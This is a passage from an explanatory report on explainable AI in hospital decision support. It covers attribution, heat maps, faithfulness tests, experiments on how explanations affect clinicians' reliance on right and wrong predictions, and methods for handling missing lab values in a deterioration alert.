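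The attribution also does not show that the prediction is correct. If someone had set the formula's constant at −3 instead of the correct −4, this patient's log-odds would be 0 instead of −1, a risk of 50%, but lactate and heart rate would each still add 1. The attributions also depend on the baseline. Compared with an intensive care patient whose lactate is 3 and heart rate 95, the same patient gets attributions of 0.5 for lactate and 0.4 for heart rate, although the prediction is still 26.9%.

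**Heat maps**, also called saliency maps, apply a similar idea to images by colouring the areas that most influenced the output. They don't show how the model used the information in those areas. In Rudin's example, the map of evidence that a photograph of a husky showed a "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 test of seven heat-map methods against human experts on ten conditions visible on chest X-rays. Pranav Rajpurkar, who helped lead the test, concluded in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

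**Similar cases** are closer to how doctors talk to one another. Software can search its records for past patients who resemble the current one, but the model may not have used that resemblance to produce its output. A prototype network classifies images by resemblance. During training, it picks out parts of images that are typical of each class, such as the head of a particular bird species, and it then classifies a new image by adding up weighted similarities to those parts. Users therefore see a comparison that is part of the calculation, but they still have to judge whether the similarity is medically relevant.

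**Counterfactuals** describe a small change that would have reversed the output. For the patient at 26.9%, either a heart rate of 75 or a lactate of 1.6 would have brought the risk just under the 10% alert threshold. The mathematics doesn't determine which change is smaller, because heart rate is measured in beats per minute and lactate in millimoles per litre. A counterfactual is also not treatment advice, since slowing the patient's heart would lower the calculated risk without curing the infection.

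Text from a language model is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but probably the hardest to check. A system that suggests a diagnosis can also write a paragraph of reasons, but that paragraph is a separate output and may not match the computation that produced the diagnosis. Abgrall and colleagues list the obstacles to checking such explanations: the models are very complex, companies restrict access to their inner workings, and there are no clear benchmarks for a good explanation.

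### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it makes sense to a clinician. The asthma rule faithfully described a pattern the model had learned, and it was valuable because it looked wrong. Half of the clinicians Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations that fitted their own way of thinking. A vendor who designed for that preference could end up hiding the faults that explanations are supposed to expose.

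A common measure of faithfulness is how often a simple explanatory model gives the same output as the black box. Rudin argues that 90% agreement is too low, since users cannot tell which 10% of the explanations are wrong. If the disagreements were spread evenly, about 150 of the invented hospital's 1,500 alerts a year would come with a wrong explanation.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the explanatory model uses the same inputs as the original. If patients with high lactate usually breathe fast, an explanatory model could reproduce most of the alerts from breathing rate, which the invented formula never uses. Rudin thinks this happened when ProPublica journalists approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race. Their formula could mimic the score even if COMPAS used only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

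Better tests intervene on the model or its inputs:

- **Known answer.** Run the explanation method on a model whose workings are already known. For the two-input formula, it should return 1 and 1 for the patient above, and nothing for breathing rate.
- **Changed input.** Reset the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output moves as expected. Resetting lactate to 2 should bring the risk down to 11.9%. With many related inputs, this can create a patient unlike any real one, so a strange result is hard to interpret.
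- **Scrambled model.** Replace the model's learned weights with random ones. A heat map that hardly changes cannot be describing what the model learned. Rudin notes that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, which are in the image whatever the model does.
- **Small disturbance.** Alter the inputs slightly, so that the output stays the same. The explanation should stay much the same too.

A hospital can run the changed-input test itself with made-up patients, and can also use it to check written reasons. If the text says a diagnosis is based on a raised lactate, staff can enter a normal value and see whether the diagnosis changes. The scrambled-model test requires access to the model, so the hospital should ask the vendor for the results.

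*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that, under its definition of "informative", common explanations of single predictions are uninformative if one assumes little or nothing about the model. These include gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input, and counterfactuals. Counterfactuals become informative if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. An explanation of one alert is therefore more useful to a hospital when the vendor can also state something about how the model behaves in general.

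### Whether to demand explanations at all

To avoid these difficulties, Rudin recommends using readable models instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin finds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data, meaning named measurements such as blood results. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, yet a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. Rudin's explanation is that many different models usually fit a finite dataset almost equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes a readable one.

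The word "probably" is needed because the argument describes what to expect and doesn't guarantee a result for any particular task. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that readable models cannot adequately handle many real problems. *No silver bullet* adds that even a decision tree can include irrelevant conditions in its reasons, so people still need software to work out which conditions mattered.

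*Stop comparing spells* poses the dilemma with two hypothetical models for predicting cardiac arrest, a readable one that catches 75% of cases and an opaque one that catches 85%. In the invented hospital, the opaque model would flag 50 more deteriorating patients each year. The paper's first response is that such gaps often reflect too little effort on the readable model. A hospital can check this by adopting one of Rudin's proposals, that anyone selling a black box must report how well readable methods do on the same task. It could require this in its tender without waiting for a law.

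Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist, is more willing to accept black boxes but distrusts the explanations that come with them. In a 2021 article, Ghassemi and two colleagues called post-hoc explanations of individual decisions a false hope and argued for rigorous validation instead. The University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes* reports the same concern. Other critics, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, say such explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works.

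Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without replicating the model's reasoning. They argue it can give users a working sense of how the system behaves, improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments can test the claim about accuracy. The claim about justification looks weakest, because a doctor could give a patient or a court a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the output.

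Ghassemi does see a use for explanations in auditing, according to Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. An auditor is in a much better position to use them than a nurse, who has one alert and a few minutes. The auditor can look at hundreds of cases, suspect that the model relies on priests' visits, remove that input and measure what happens.

The philosopher Alex John London questions the demand for explanations. Doctors used aspirin for pain long before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Surgeons, on the other hand, have performed needlessly drastic operations for breast cancer because of persuasive theories. London therefore puts careful testing ahead of explanation, and thinks a general preference for simpler but less accurate models endangers patients. On this view, the asthma model correctly predicted who would die under the usual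 care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, largely agrees, calling the model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

The comparison with drugs is fair only if the model has evidence like a drug's. London asks for prospective trials with clinically meaningful endpoints, but very few authorised devices have had such a trial. Models can also be more fragile than drugs, since a model can stop working when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. Other critics object that patients' health depends on more than accuracy. Staff may make better use of a slightly less accurate model if they can understand it.

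The asthma case is a problem for London's argument too. Using the dangerous pattern would have improved the model's score on stored records, because the pattern held in both the test data and the training data. If the model had not been readable, the problem might first have appeared in a trial, after doctors had sent patients with asthma home.

Reading a model and validating it therefore catch different faults, and Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, recommends combining practical explanations with thorough testing in real clinical settings. For an alert based on vital signs and blood tests, the invented hospital should start with a readable model and require proof that any black box finds substantially more patients. If one does, the hospital should base its adoption decision on the trial evidence and use the explanations mainly to find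 faults.

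## Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An explanation can describe a model faithfully without helping the nurse who reads it. Hatherley and colleagues claim that explanations make clinicians and AI more accurate together. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians cases with and without explanations and counting the mistakes.

### The basic test

Clinicians first judge a set of cases without the model, then with its prediction, and then with the prediction and an explanation. A vendor who skips the second stage can credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the prediction.

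Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) used this design in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head, repeating the task at each stage with at least 24 hours between stages. Following the same people through all three stages shows how each responds to the advice. However, the explanation always comes last, so improvement from practice can look like a benefit of the explanation. Other researchers avoid this by randomly assigning clinicians to different kinds of advice, which takes more participants because clinicians differ in skill.

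A test of explanations has to include cases where the algorithm is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported a benefit, but all the advice in the experiment was correct, so a participant who followed it blindly would have done very well. In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) included wrong predictions when they tested 87 optometrists, who had to decide how urgently patients with glaucoma needed a specialist. The AI was right on 80% of the cases, according to an earlier version of the paper, and each optometrist saw only one wrong prediction with each type of advice. The researchers also chose cases on which their two models made identical predictions, so that only the explanations differed.

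Another check is to replace the real explanations with nonsensical ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports doing this in ten cases. The researchers kept the recommended insulin dose but shuffled the factors and their contributions, without telling the physicians. If physicians follow advice as readily with a nonsensical explanation as with a real one, the explanation's content is not what persuades them.

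### Measuring reliance

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved a clinician's estimate:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates that a fetus is 200 days old, the model's estimate is 180, and the sonographer settles on 190. The weight of advice is (200 − 190) / (200 − 180) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the sonographer ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. The measure is unstable when the first estimate is close to the model's, so Nicolson and colleagues excluded those cases.

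A high weight of advice is good only if the model deserves it. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is the better judge and not following it when it is the worse one. Nicolson and colleagues compare each first estimate with the model's and then check whether the clinician moved towards the model. In the example, the verdict depends on the true age:

| True age | Closer at the start | Sonographer moves to 190 | Sonographer stays at 200 |
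|---|---|---|---|
| 185 days | Model | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| 198 days | Sonographer | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Under this definition, a sonographer can over-rely on the model and still end up with a more accurate estimate. If the true age is 192 days, the sonographer's first estimate is closer than the model's, so moving to 190 counts as over-reliance even though it cuts the error from eight days to two. A buyer should therefore ask for the errors as well as the reliance figures.

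For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent measures are how often people follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice. A figure that combines the two can rise even when one of them gets worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The explanations made people more willing to follow advice but no better at telling correct advice from wrong.

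A test can observe over-reliance, but automation bias is only one possible cause of it. A clinician may also follow wrong advice because the case is hard and they have no better idea. Confidence ratings help to separate these causes, since a clinician who is guessing should report low confidence. Most tests also record the time taken, because adding a minute to every alert is a drawback even if the explanation improves decisions.

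### How much an explanation adds to the prediction

In the ultrasound experiment, clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the prediction, and to 14.3 when they also saw an explanation comparing parts of the image with similar parts of earlier scans. The second improvement was not statistically significant. Based on a rough calculation from the ten individual results, the explanation's average effect could be anywhere from a 4.5-day reduction in error to a 1.7-day increase.

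Individual results also varied widely around the average. Six participants did better with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. One participant lost interest in the algorithm after seeing its explanations and stopped looking at its predictions.

The average weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71 and appropriate reliance from 66% to 69%, but neither change was significant. Confidence rose slightly, but this may be because participants were judging the images for the third time. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. Their larger error is more understandable given that sonographers normally measure the head and had no training in judging age by eye.

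Other experiments show a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the algorithm's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. This was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated at low risk of bias. In the study by Gomez and colleagues, optometrists were right 51% of the time alone and 60% of the time with AI, and explanations did not improve their accuracy further. Post-hoc explanations, which listed the three most important inputs, made the optometrists more likely to follow wrong recommendations.

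Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, report a better result. Their model looks for diabetic eye disease in small patches of a retinal photograph and adds up the evidence, so the patches it highlights are part of its calculation. Six ophthalmologists were 61.1% accurate alone, 75.8% with the prediction and 78.6% with the highlighted patches. Their average decision took 15.2 seconds alone, 15.9 with the prediction and 11.7 with the patches. The patches presumably saved time because the disease causes tiny lesions and the doctors could look straight at them. Three of the six ophthalmologists co-wrote the paper, so an independent group should repeat the test.

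Explanations do not always save time. Nicolson and colleagues found no significant difference in speed, with averages of 17.2 seconds per image before explanations and 19.6 with them. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) treats efficiency as a main question for ophthalmologists' work, alongside accuracy and the tool's fit with their routine.

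### When the model is wrong

The main safety argument for explanations is that they help clinicians catch bad predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each assessed two cases without AI and six with it, including three with predictions from a deliberately biased model.

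One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have been a strong hint that something was wrong.

The Hospitalist reports that clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them, so even with the maps, clinicians did much worse than they had with no AI. Most of the loss came from diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

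The next table sets these results beside the other experiments that separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation.

| Experiment | Effect of the prediction | Further effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary model | +2.9 points | +1.5 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | −11.3 points | +2.2 points |
| Neurosurgeons reading brain scans | +5.2 points | +0.8 points |
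| Djoumessi and colleagues | +14.7 points | +2.8 points |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Error 7.8 days smaller | Error 1.4 days smaller |

Explanations may fail to protect clinicians from bad advice partly because clinicians don't examine them more closely when the advice is unsafe. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked during simulated cases. The physicians paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but no more attention to the explanations beside them. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were also had no relation to how long they looked at them. In the ultrasound experiment, however, participants who called the explanations helpful tended to improve. Given these conflicting results, a satisfaction survey is weak evidence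 of whether explanations help.

### Written reasoning

Explanations written by a language model may be more persuasive than heat maps because they are so easy to read. In *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of output in two experiments on skin disease. Participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence level, either alone or with a heat map, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. In half of the design, participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and in the other half they saw the AI's answer first.

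In one experiment, 623 lay people had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the detailed results. AI raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended on whether the AI was right:

| Advice shown to lay people | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
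|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations produced the largest average gain, 7.7 points, because the AI was right on ten of every twelve images. They also worsened decisions the most on the two images it got wrong.

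The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph. The proportion who put the correct diagnosis first rose by 21.5 percentage points with AI. The gain was largest with the prediction alone and smallest with written explanations, although that difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. Another possible explanation is that the physicians put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

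With the written explanations, however, physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy better than it did without AI. That could be useful on a ward if it led unsure doctors to ask for a second opinion.

Radiologists benefited more from written reasoning in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three outputs from GPT-4, now an old model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments.

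Radiologists who saw an AI model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

The figures support a narrower conclusion, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. Its first diagnosis was right on 80% of cases in the step-by-step group, 75% in the plain group and 65% in the group that saw a list. Part of the radiologists' advantage therefore came from better advice. Step-by-step reasoning was still favoured after a statistical adjustment for this, but there was no significant effect when the researchers analysed only the cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong.

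Step-by-step reasoning also didn't make radiologists better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. They followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning and 25% to 31% of those that came without it. When they were given a list of five diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice much more often, at least 63% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list may look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth possibility.

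### How the wording changes behaviour

Clinicians can respond differently to the same prediction depending on how the software explains it. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who were deciding on blood products before an operation. They were more likely to accept the recommendation when it came with an explanation in clinical terms than when it came alone or with SHAP values. Higher acceptance doesn't show that decisions improved, even if a vendor cites it as a success, because the clinical explanations could also make doctors accept bad recommendations.

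In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students reported better understanding and more trust with one explanation method than with SHAP. When the researchers controlled for format, the advantage seemed to come mainly from a preference for text. A hospital comparing two products could easily credit the explanation method for an advantage that comes from how the explanations are presented.

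The wording of AI advice also affects whether people pass on a model's bias. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts summaries of calls to a mental health crisis line and asked them to choose between sending medical help and sending the police. Some participants had no AI advice. Others saw either a prescriptive recommendation for one of the two options or a descriptive flag that the call carried a risk of violence. The advice came from either an unbiased model or one trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

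The clinicians showed no significant bias without AI. When the biased model gave them prescriptive advice, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. When the same model gave them descriptive flags instead, neither difference was significant.

The uncertainty ranges for these disparities overlap, so they do not firmly establish that flags are safer. The evidence on how often clinicians followed the biased model is stronger. Its recommendation to call the police multiplied their odds of doing so by 2.82, while its flag had no detectable effect. However, the unbiased model's flags also had less influence than its recommendations, with odds ratios of 1.57 for flags and 2.74 for recommendations. In the invented hospital, clinicians would find "31%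 risk of deterioration" easier to disregard than "call the emergency team", whether or not the patient was deteriorating.

### Why the experiments disagree

Xu and colleagues favour expertise as the explanation. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while non-experts may use its explanation to form an opinion. Medical students on the same skin task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which fits this account. But expertise has to match the task. The clinicians in the crisis-line experiment were about as susceptible to biased recommendations as the non-experts, and the sonographers were experts at a different way of estimating age.

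If prior opinions protect people, they should do better when they form one before seeing the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues found signs that physicians deferred more when the AI went first, especially with written explanations, but the order made no difference to final accuracy. Their measure of deference is crude because it counts people as deferential if they were correct only on cases where the AI was correct. Even a physician who ignored the AI and got 11.5% of cases right would still miss both of two cases where the AI was wrong 78% of the time. By contrast, Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones hardly helped. In any case, a deterioration alert usually arrives before the nurse has formed an opinion.

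An explanation that raises accuracy in an experiment can lower it in a hospital where more of the predictions are wrong, even if people respond to it in the same way. Suppose an explanation makes staff 10 percentage points more likely to follow any prediction, right or wrong. In an experiment where the model is right on 80 of 100 cases, they make eight more correct decisions and two more wrong ones, so accuracy rises by six points. In the invented hospital, only 20 of every 100 alerts are correct, so the same explanation produces two more correct responses and eight more needless ones. Over a year, that would be 30 more responses to real deterioration and 120 more to false alarms. The hospital might still think the extra responses to real deterioration are worth the extra false alarms, but it could not judge this from the experiment's six-point gain.

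Nearly all of these experiments used written cases or stored images. A nurse on a ward can examine the patient, repeat a suspicious reading or ask a colleague, and any of these might expose a false alert. The nurse is also busier than a volunteer at a computer, and will see hundreds of alerts rather than a dozen. Over months, people may learn which explanations to distrust, or they may stop reading them. Short experiments cannot show which will happen, and none of these measured patient outcomes.

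### What to ask the vendor to show

A vendor who says that explanations make its product safer should be able to supply a test with these features:

- The participants do the same job as the people who will use the software. For the deterioration alert, that means ward nurses, not medical students or the company's own advisers.
- One group sees the prediction without an explanation, so that the explanation gets credit only for what it adds.
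- The cases include false alerts in roughly the proportion expected on the ward, and some of the errors have a systematic cause, such as a faulty sensor or a drug that raises the heart rate.
- The results give responses to correct and false alerts separately, along with the time taken and the range of individual results.
- The wording and layout are the ones the hospital will receive, because a change from a flag to an instruction could change how people respond.

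If no such test exists, the hospital can run a small one on past alerts, but the results will be imprecise. Suppose 20 nurses each judge 16 false alerts and four correct ones, and half of the nurses see explanations. Each group then makes 160 judgements of false alerts. If nurses follow about half of those alerts, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 percentage points or more between the groups. In practice the difference would need to be larger, because each nurse's answers will tend to be alike. Results for the correct alerts would be even less precise, because each nurse judges only four. A test of this size could show that an explanation is badly misleading, but it could not reliably detect a modest benefit.

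An explanation that does not improve nurses' decisions may still be useful for auditing the model. But the hospital should not count it as protection against wrong alerts, or accept more false alarms because each one comes with a list of reasons.

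## Choosing how the model handles missing values

In the invented hospital, the rule for handling a missing lactate result can determine whether an alert goes off. It also affects any explanation shown with the alert, which might list a lactate value that nobody measured.

### Why records have gaps

Staff take measurements when they think a patient needs them. Software usually divides the stay into time windows, and a value is missing if nobody measured it in that window. In *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) studied children on ventilators in a San Francisco intensive care unit. Only 0.7% of four-hour windows had no pulse reading, but 46% had no blood pH and 77% had no white cell count. Values can also be missing because a patient declines to answer a question, a test is expensive, or equipment fails.

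Statisticians sort gaps by what the chance of a missing value depends on:

- **Missing completely at random.** The chance has nothing to do with the patient. For example, a technician forgets to enter a result.
- **Missing at random.** The chance depends only on information that is in the record. Suppose doctors order lactate mainly for patients with low blood pressure, and among patients with the same blood pressure it is a matter of luck who gets the test. The recorded blood pressure then accounts for the gaps.
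- **Missing not at random.** The chance depends on something that is not in the record, often the missing value itself. In an example from Digitale and colleagues, a doctor orders no lactate test because they expect a normal result. The doctor may be going by how the patient looks, which the record does not capture.

If lactate is missing at random, developers can estimate it from tested patients with similar records. If it is missing not at random, that estimate may be wrong, because tested and untested patients with similar records may have different lactate levels. Developers can't tell from the data which type applies without the missing values, so the hospital has to ask the people who order the tests how they decide whom to test.

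### When a gap is informative

Missingness is informative when the absence of a value helps predict the patient's risk. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of cholesterol tests in general practice. A family doctor often skips the test because the patient seems to be at low risk, so patients without a result may do better than patients with one, whatever the result. Groenwold also cites a study of common laboratory tests in which the time of the request often predicted death within three years better than the result did.

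Suppose 4,000 of the invented hospital's 10,000 patients have a lactate result and 400 of them deteriorate, a rate of 10%. Of the 6,000 without a result, 100 deteriorate, or 1.7%. Software that fills in the typical value of 2 gives an untested patient with a heart rate of 80 a risk of 4.7%, nearly three times the average for untested patients. But some of those 6,000 have only just arrived, and a doctor may have misjudged others, so the missing test does not mean that these patients are at low risk.

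### What the software can do at the bedside

A patient might have a heart rate of 80, a low systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) of 80, and no lactate result.

The software can refuse to predict when a value is missing. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2021), in *Missing data was handled inconsistently in UK prediction models*, reviewed 23 models that NICE recommends and found that 57% required complete data. Requiring complete data suits a calculator that a doctor fills in by hand, because the doctor sees the empty box and can order the test, but it suits a background alert badly because nobody sees that a value is missing.

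Mean imputation replaces a missing value with the average from the development data. Here the average is 2, so the risk is 4.7% and no alert goes off. The method is common. *A computerised decision support system for cardiovascular risk management* describes a dashboard in Utrecht that used it for some missing blood and urine results.

Regression imputation estimates the missing value from the patient's other data. Suppose the developers found this relationship among tested patients:

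lactate = 2 + 0.05 × (120 − systolic blood pressure)

A blood pressure of 80 gives an estimated lactate of 4. The risk is then 11.9%, and the alert goes off.

Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for a missing one, to reflect the uncertainty about the real value. If the draws for lactate are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the predicted risks are 4.7%, 7.6%, 11.9%, 18.2% and 26.9%, which average 13.9%. This average is higher than the 11.9% risk at a lactate of 4, because risk climbs faster above that value than it falls below it.

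A missing indicator is an extra input that equals 1 when the result is absent and 0 when it is present. Developers usually combine it with a filled-in value. In the invented hospital, a coefficient of −1.08 would lower the estimate for an untested patient with a heart rate of 80 from 4.7% to 1.7%. That is in line with the average for untested patients, but the patient with low blood pressure would also get 1.7%.

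Developers can also fit a separate model for each pattern of available data. Two inputs, such as lactate and heart rate, require four models: one using both, one using lactate alone, one using heart rate alone, and one using neither, which gives every patient the same risk. P inputs require 2^P models, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and more than a million for twenty. Many patterns will have too few patients to learn from.

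Some algorithms accept records with missing values. Gradient-boosted trees, for example, combine many small decision trees made of splits such as "is lactate above 3?". In the version that Digitale and colleagues used, the algorithm learns during training which side of a split to send patients with no value to, so as to minimise its errors. The model can therefore use clinicians' testing habits to make predictions, even if no developer decided that it should.

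Finally, the software can carry forward the patient's last result, if there is one.

| Method | Needed at the moment of prediction | Result for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to predict | Every input | No risk shown |
| Mean imputation | The stored average | 4.7%, no alert |
| Regression imputation | The stored equation and a blood pressure | 11.9%, alert |
| Multiple imputation | The imputation models, and often the development data | 13.9% on average, alert |
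| Mean with missing indicator | The stored average, and unchanged testing habits | 1.7%, no alert |
| Separate models | All four models, and unchanged testing habits | About 1.7%, no alert |
| Algorithm that accepts gaps | Nothing extra, but changed testing habits can mislead it | Depends on the training data |
| Last value carried forward | An earlier result | No risk shown |

### Why the unknown outcome complicates multiple imputation

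Medical researchers usually regard multiple imputation as the best way to fill in missing values when they want to measure the effect of a risk factor. It works for that purpose only if the imputation takes account of the outcome, which here is whether the patient deteriorated. Suppose that, among patients with the same blood pressure, those who later deteriorated tended to have higher lactate. Imputation that ignored the outcome would fill in similar lactate values for both groups, and lactate would look less predictive than it is.

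Regression imputation, by contrast, should not use the outcome. It fills in a single value without random scatter, so using the outcome to choose that value makes lactate look more predictive than it is. *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2025) cites a mathematical proof of both rules.

Nobody knows the outcome at the bedside, because the model is supposed to predict it. The standard workaround is to add the new patient to the development data, rerun the imputation to fill in both the outcome and the lactate, and then predict the outcome from the result. Mi and colleagues point out that the hospital would have to store the development data securely and wait for the computation. Digitale and colleagues found this approach infeasible with a dataset as large as theirs.

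Developers can instead supply the imputation models alongside the prediction model. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a paper on patients in hospital with covid-19, proposes using the imputation models to fill in a new patient's missing values, then reporting the average risk and the range across the imputed draws.

Another option is to leave the outcome out of the imputation from the start. Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, tested this on simulated patients. They varied how often a predictor was missing (from 10% to 75% of patients) and why, in 864 combinations. When values were missing in use, the model's predictions were far better calibrated if the developers had also imputed without the outcome during development, even though this biased the model's coefficients.

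Sisk and colleagues found that regression imputation did about as well as multiple imputation when it left out the outcome, but performed poorly when it included the outcome. Multiple imputation was more stable across conditions. A hospital needs only a stored equation to run regression imputation, so these results make it a serious candidate.

### Using the same method from development to the ward

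Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, extended the comparison to the testing stage. They call a set of methods compatible if the method used in development makes the model perform as well as possible under the method used on patients, and the method used in testing gives an unbiased estimate of that performance.

The simulation had one predictor that was always present and another that was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. It used 100,000 patients for development and another 100,000 for testing, and ran 600 scenarios 100 times each. The reasons for missing values could differ between development and testing. The simulation compared complete-case analysis (dropping anyone with a missing value), mean imputation, regression imputation, multiple imputation with and without the outcome, and separate models for each pattern of missing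 values.

For a model that requires users to enter every value, the safest choice was to develop and test it on complete records, or to fill the gaps by multiple imputation that included the outcome. Imputation worked when the gaps depended on the recorded predictor or the outcome, but failed when they depended on the missing value itself, as when a doctor skips a lactate test because the result would probably be normal.

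For software that will accept missing values, the only consistently reliable policy was to handle them by the same method when developing, testing and using the model. For example, every model developed with a method other than mean imputation lost calibration when the software used mean imputation on patients. Testing a model with multiple imputation and then using it with mean imputation, a combination common in published work, gave biased estimates of its performance.

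A rough calculation from the simulation's settings shows how large the error can be for one patient. In the main scenario, two predictors, A and B, have a correlation of 0.75. Each adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the outcome for every standard deviation above its average, and 20% of patients have the outcome. If a patient's B is two standard deviations above average and A is missing, mean imputation treats A as average, so a model developed on complete data gives a risk of about 35%. But patients with a B that high have, on average, an A 1.5 standard deviations above average, which makes the risk about 54%. A model developed with mean imputation would give B more weight, partly making up for the missing A.

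Tsvetanova and colleagues then used real records of 6,600 patients who had lung surgery in Manchester or Liverpool, of whom 204 died within 90 days. A lung-function measurement was missing for 1,208 patients, and creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, for 606. For software that would use regression or multiple imputation on patients, testing with either method gave similar results, but testing with mean imputation, separate models or complete cases caused quite large errors in estimated performance. If a model used mean imputation both in development and on patients, most other ways of testing it caused only small errors. Missing data may be a bigger problem than these records suggest, because the registry had already removed any variable that was missing for more than 20% of patients.

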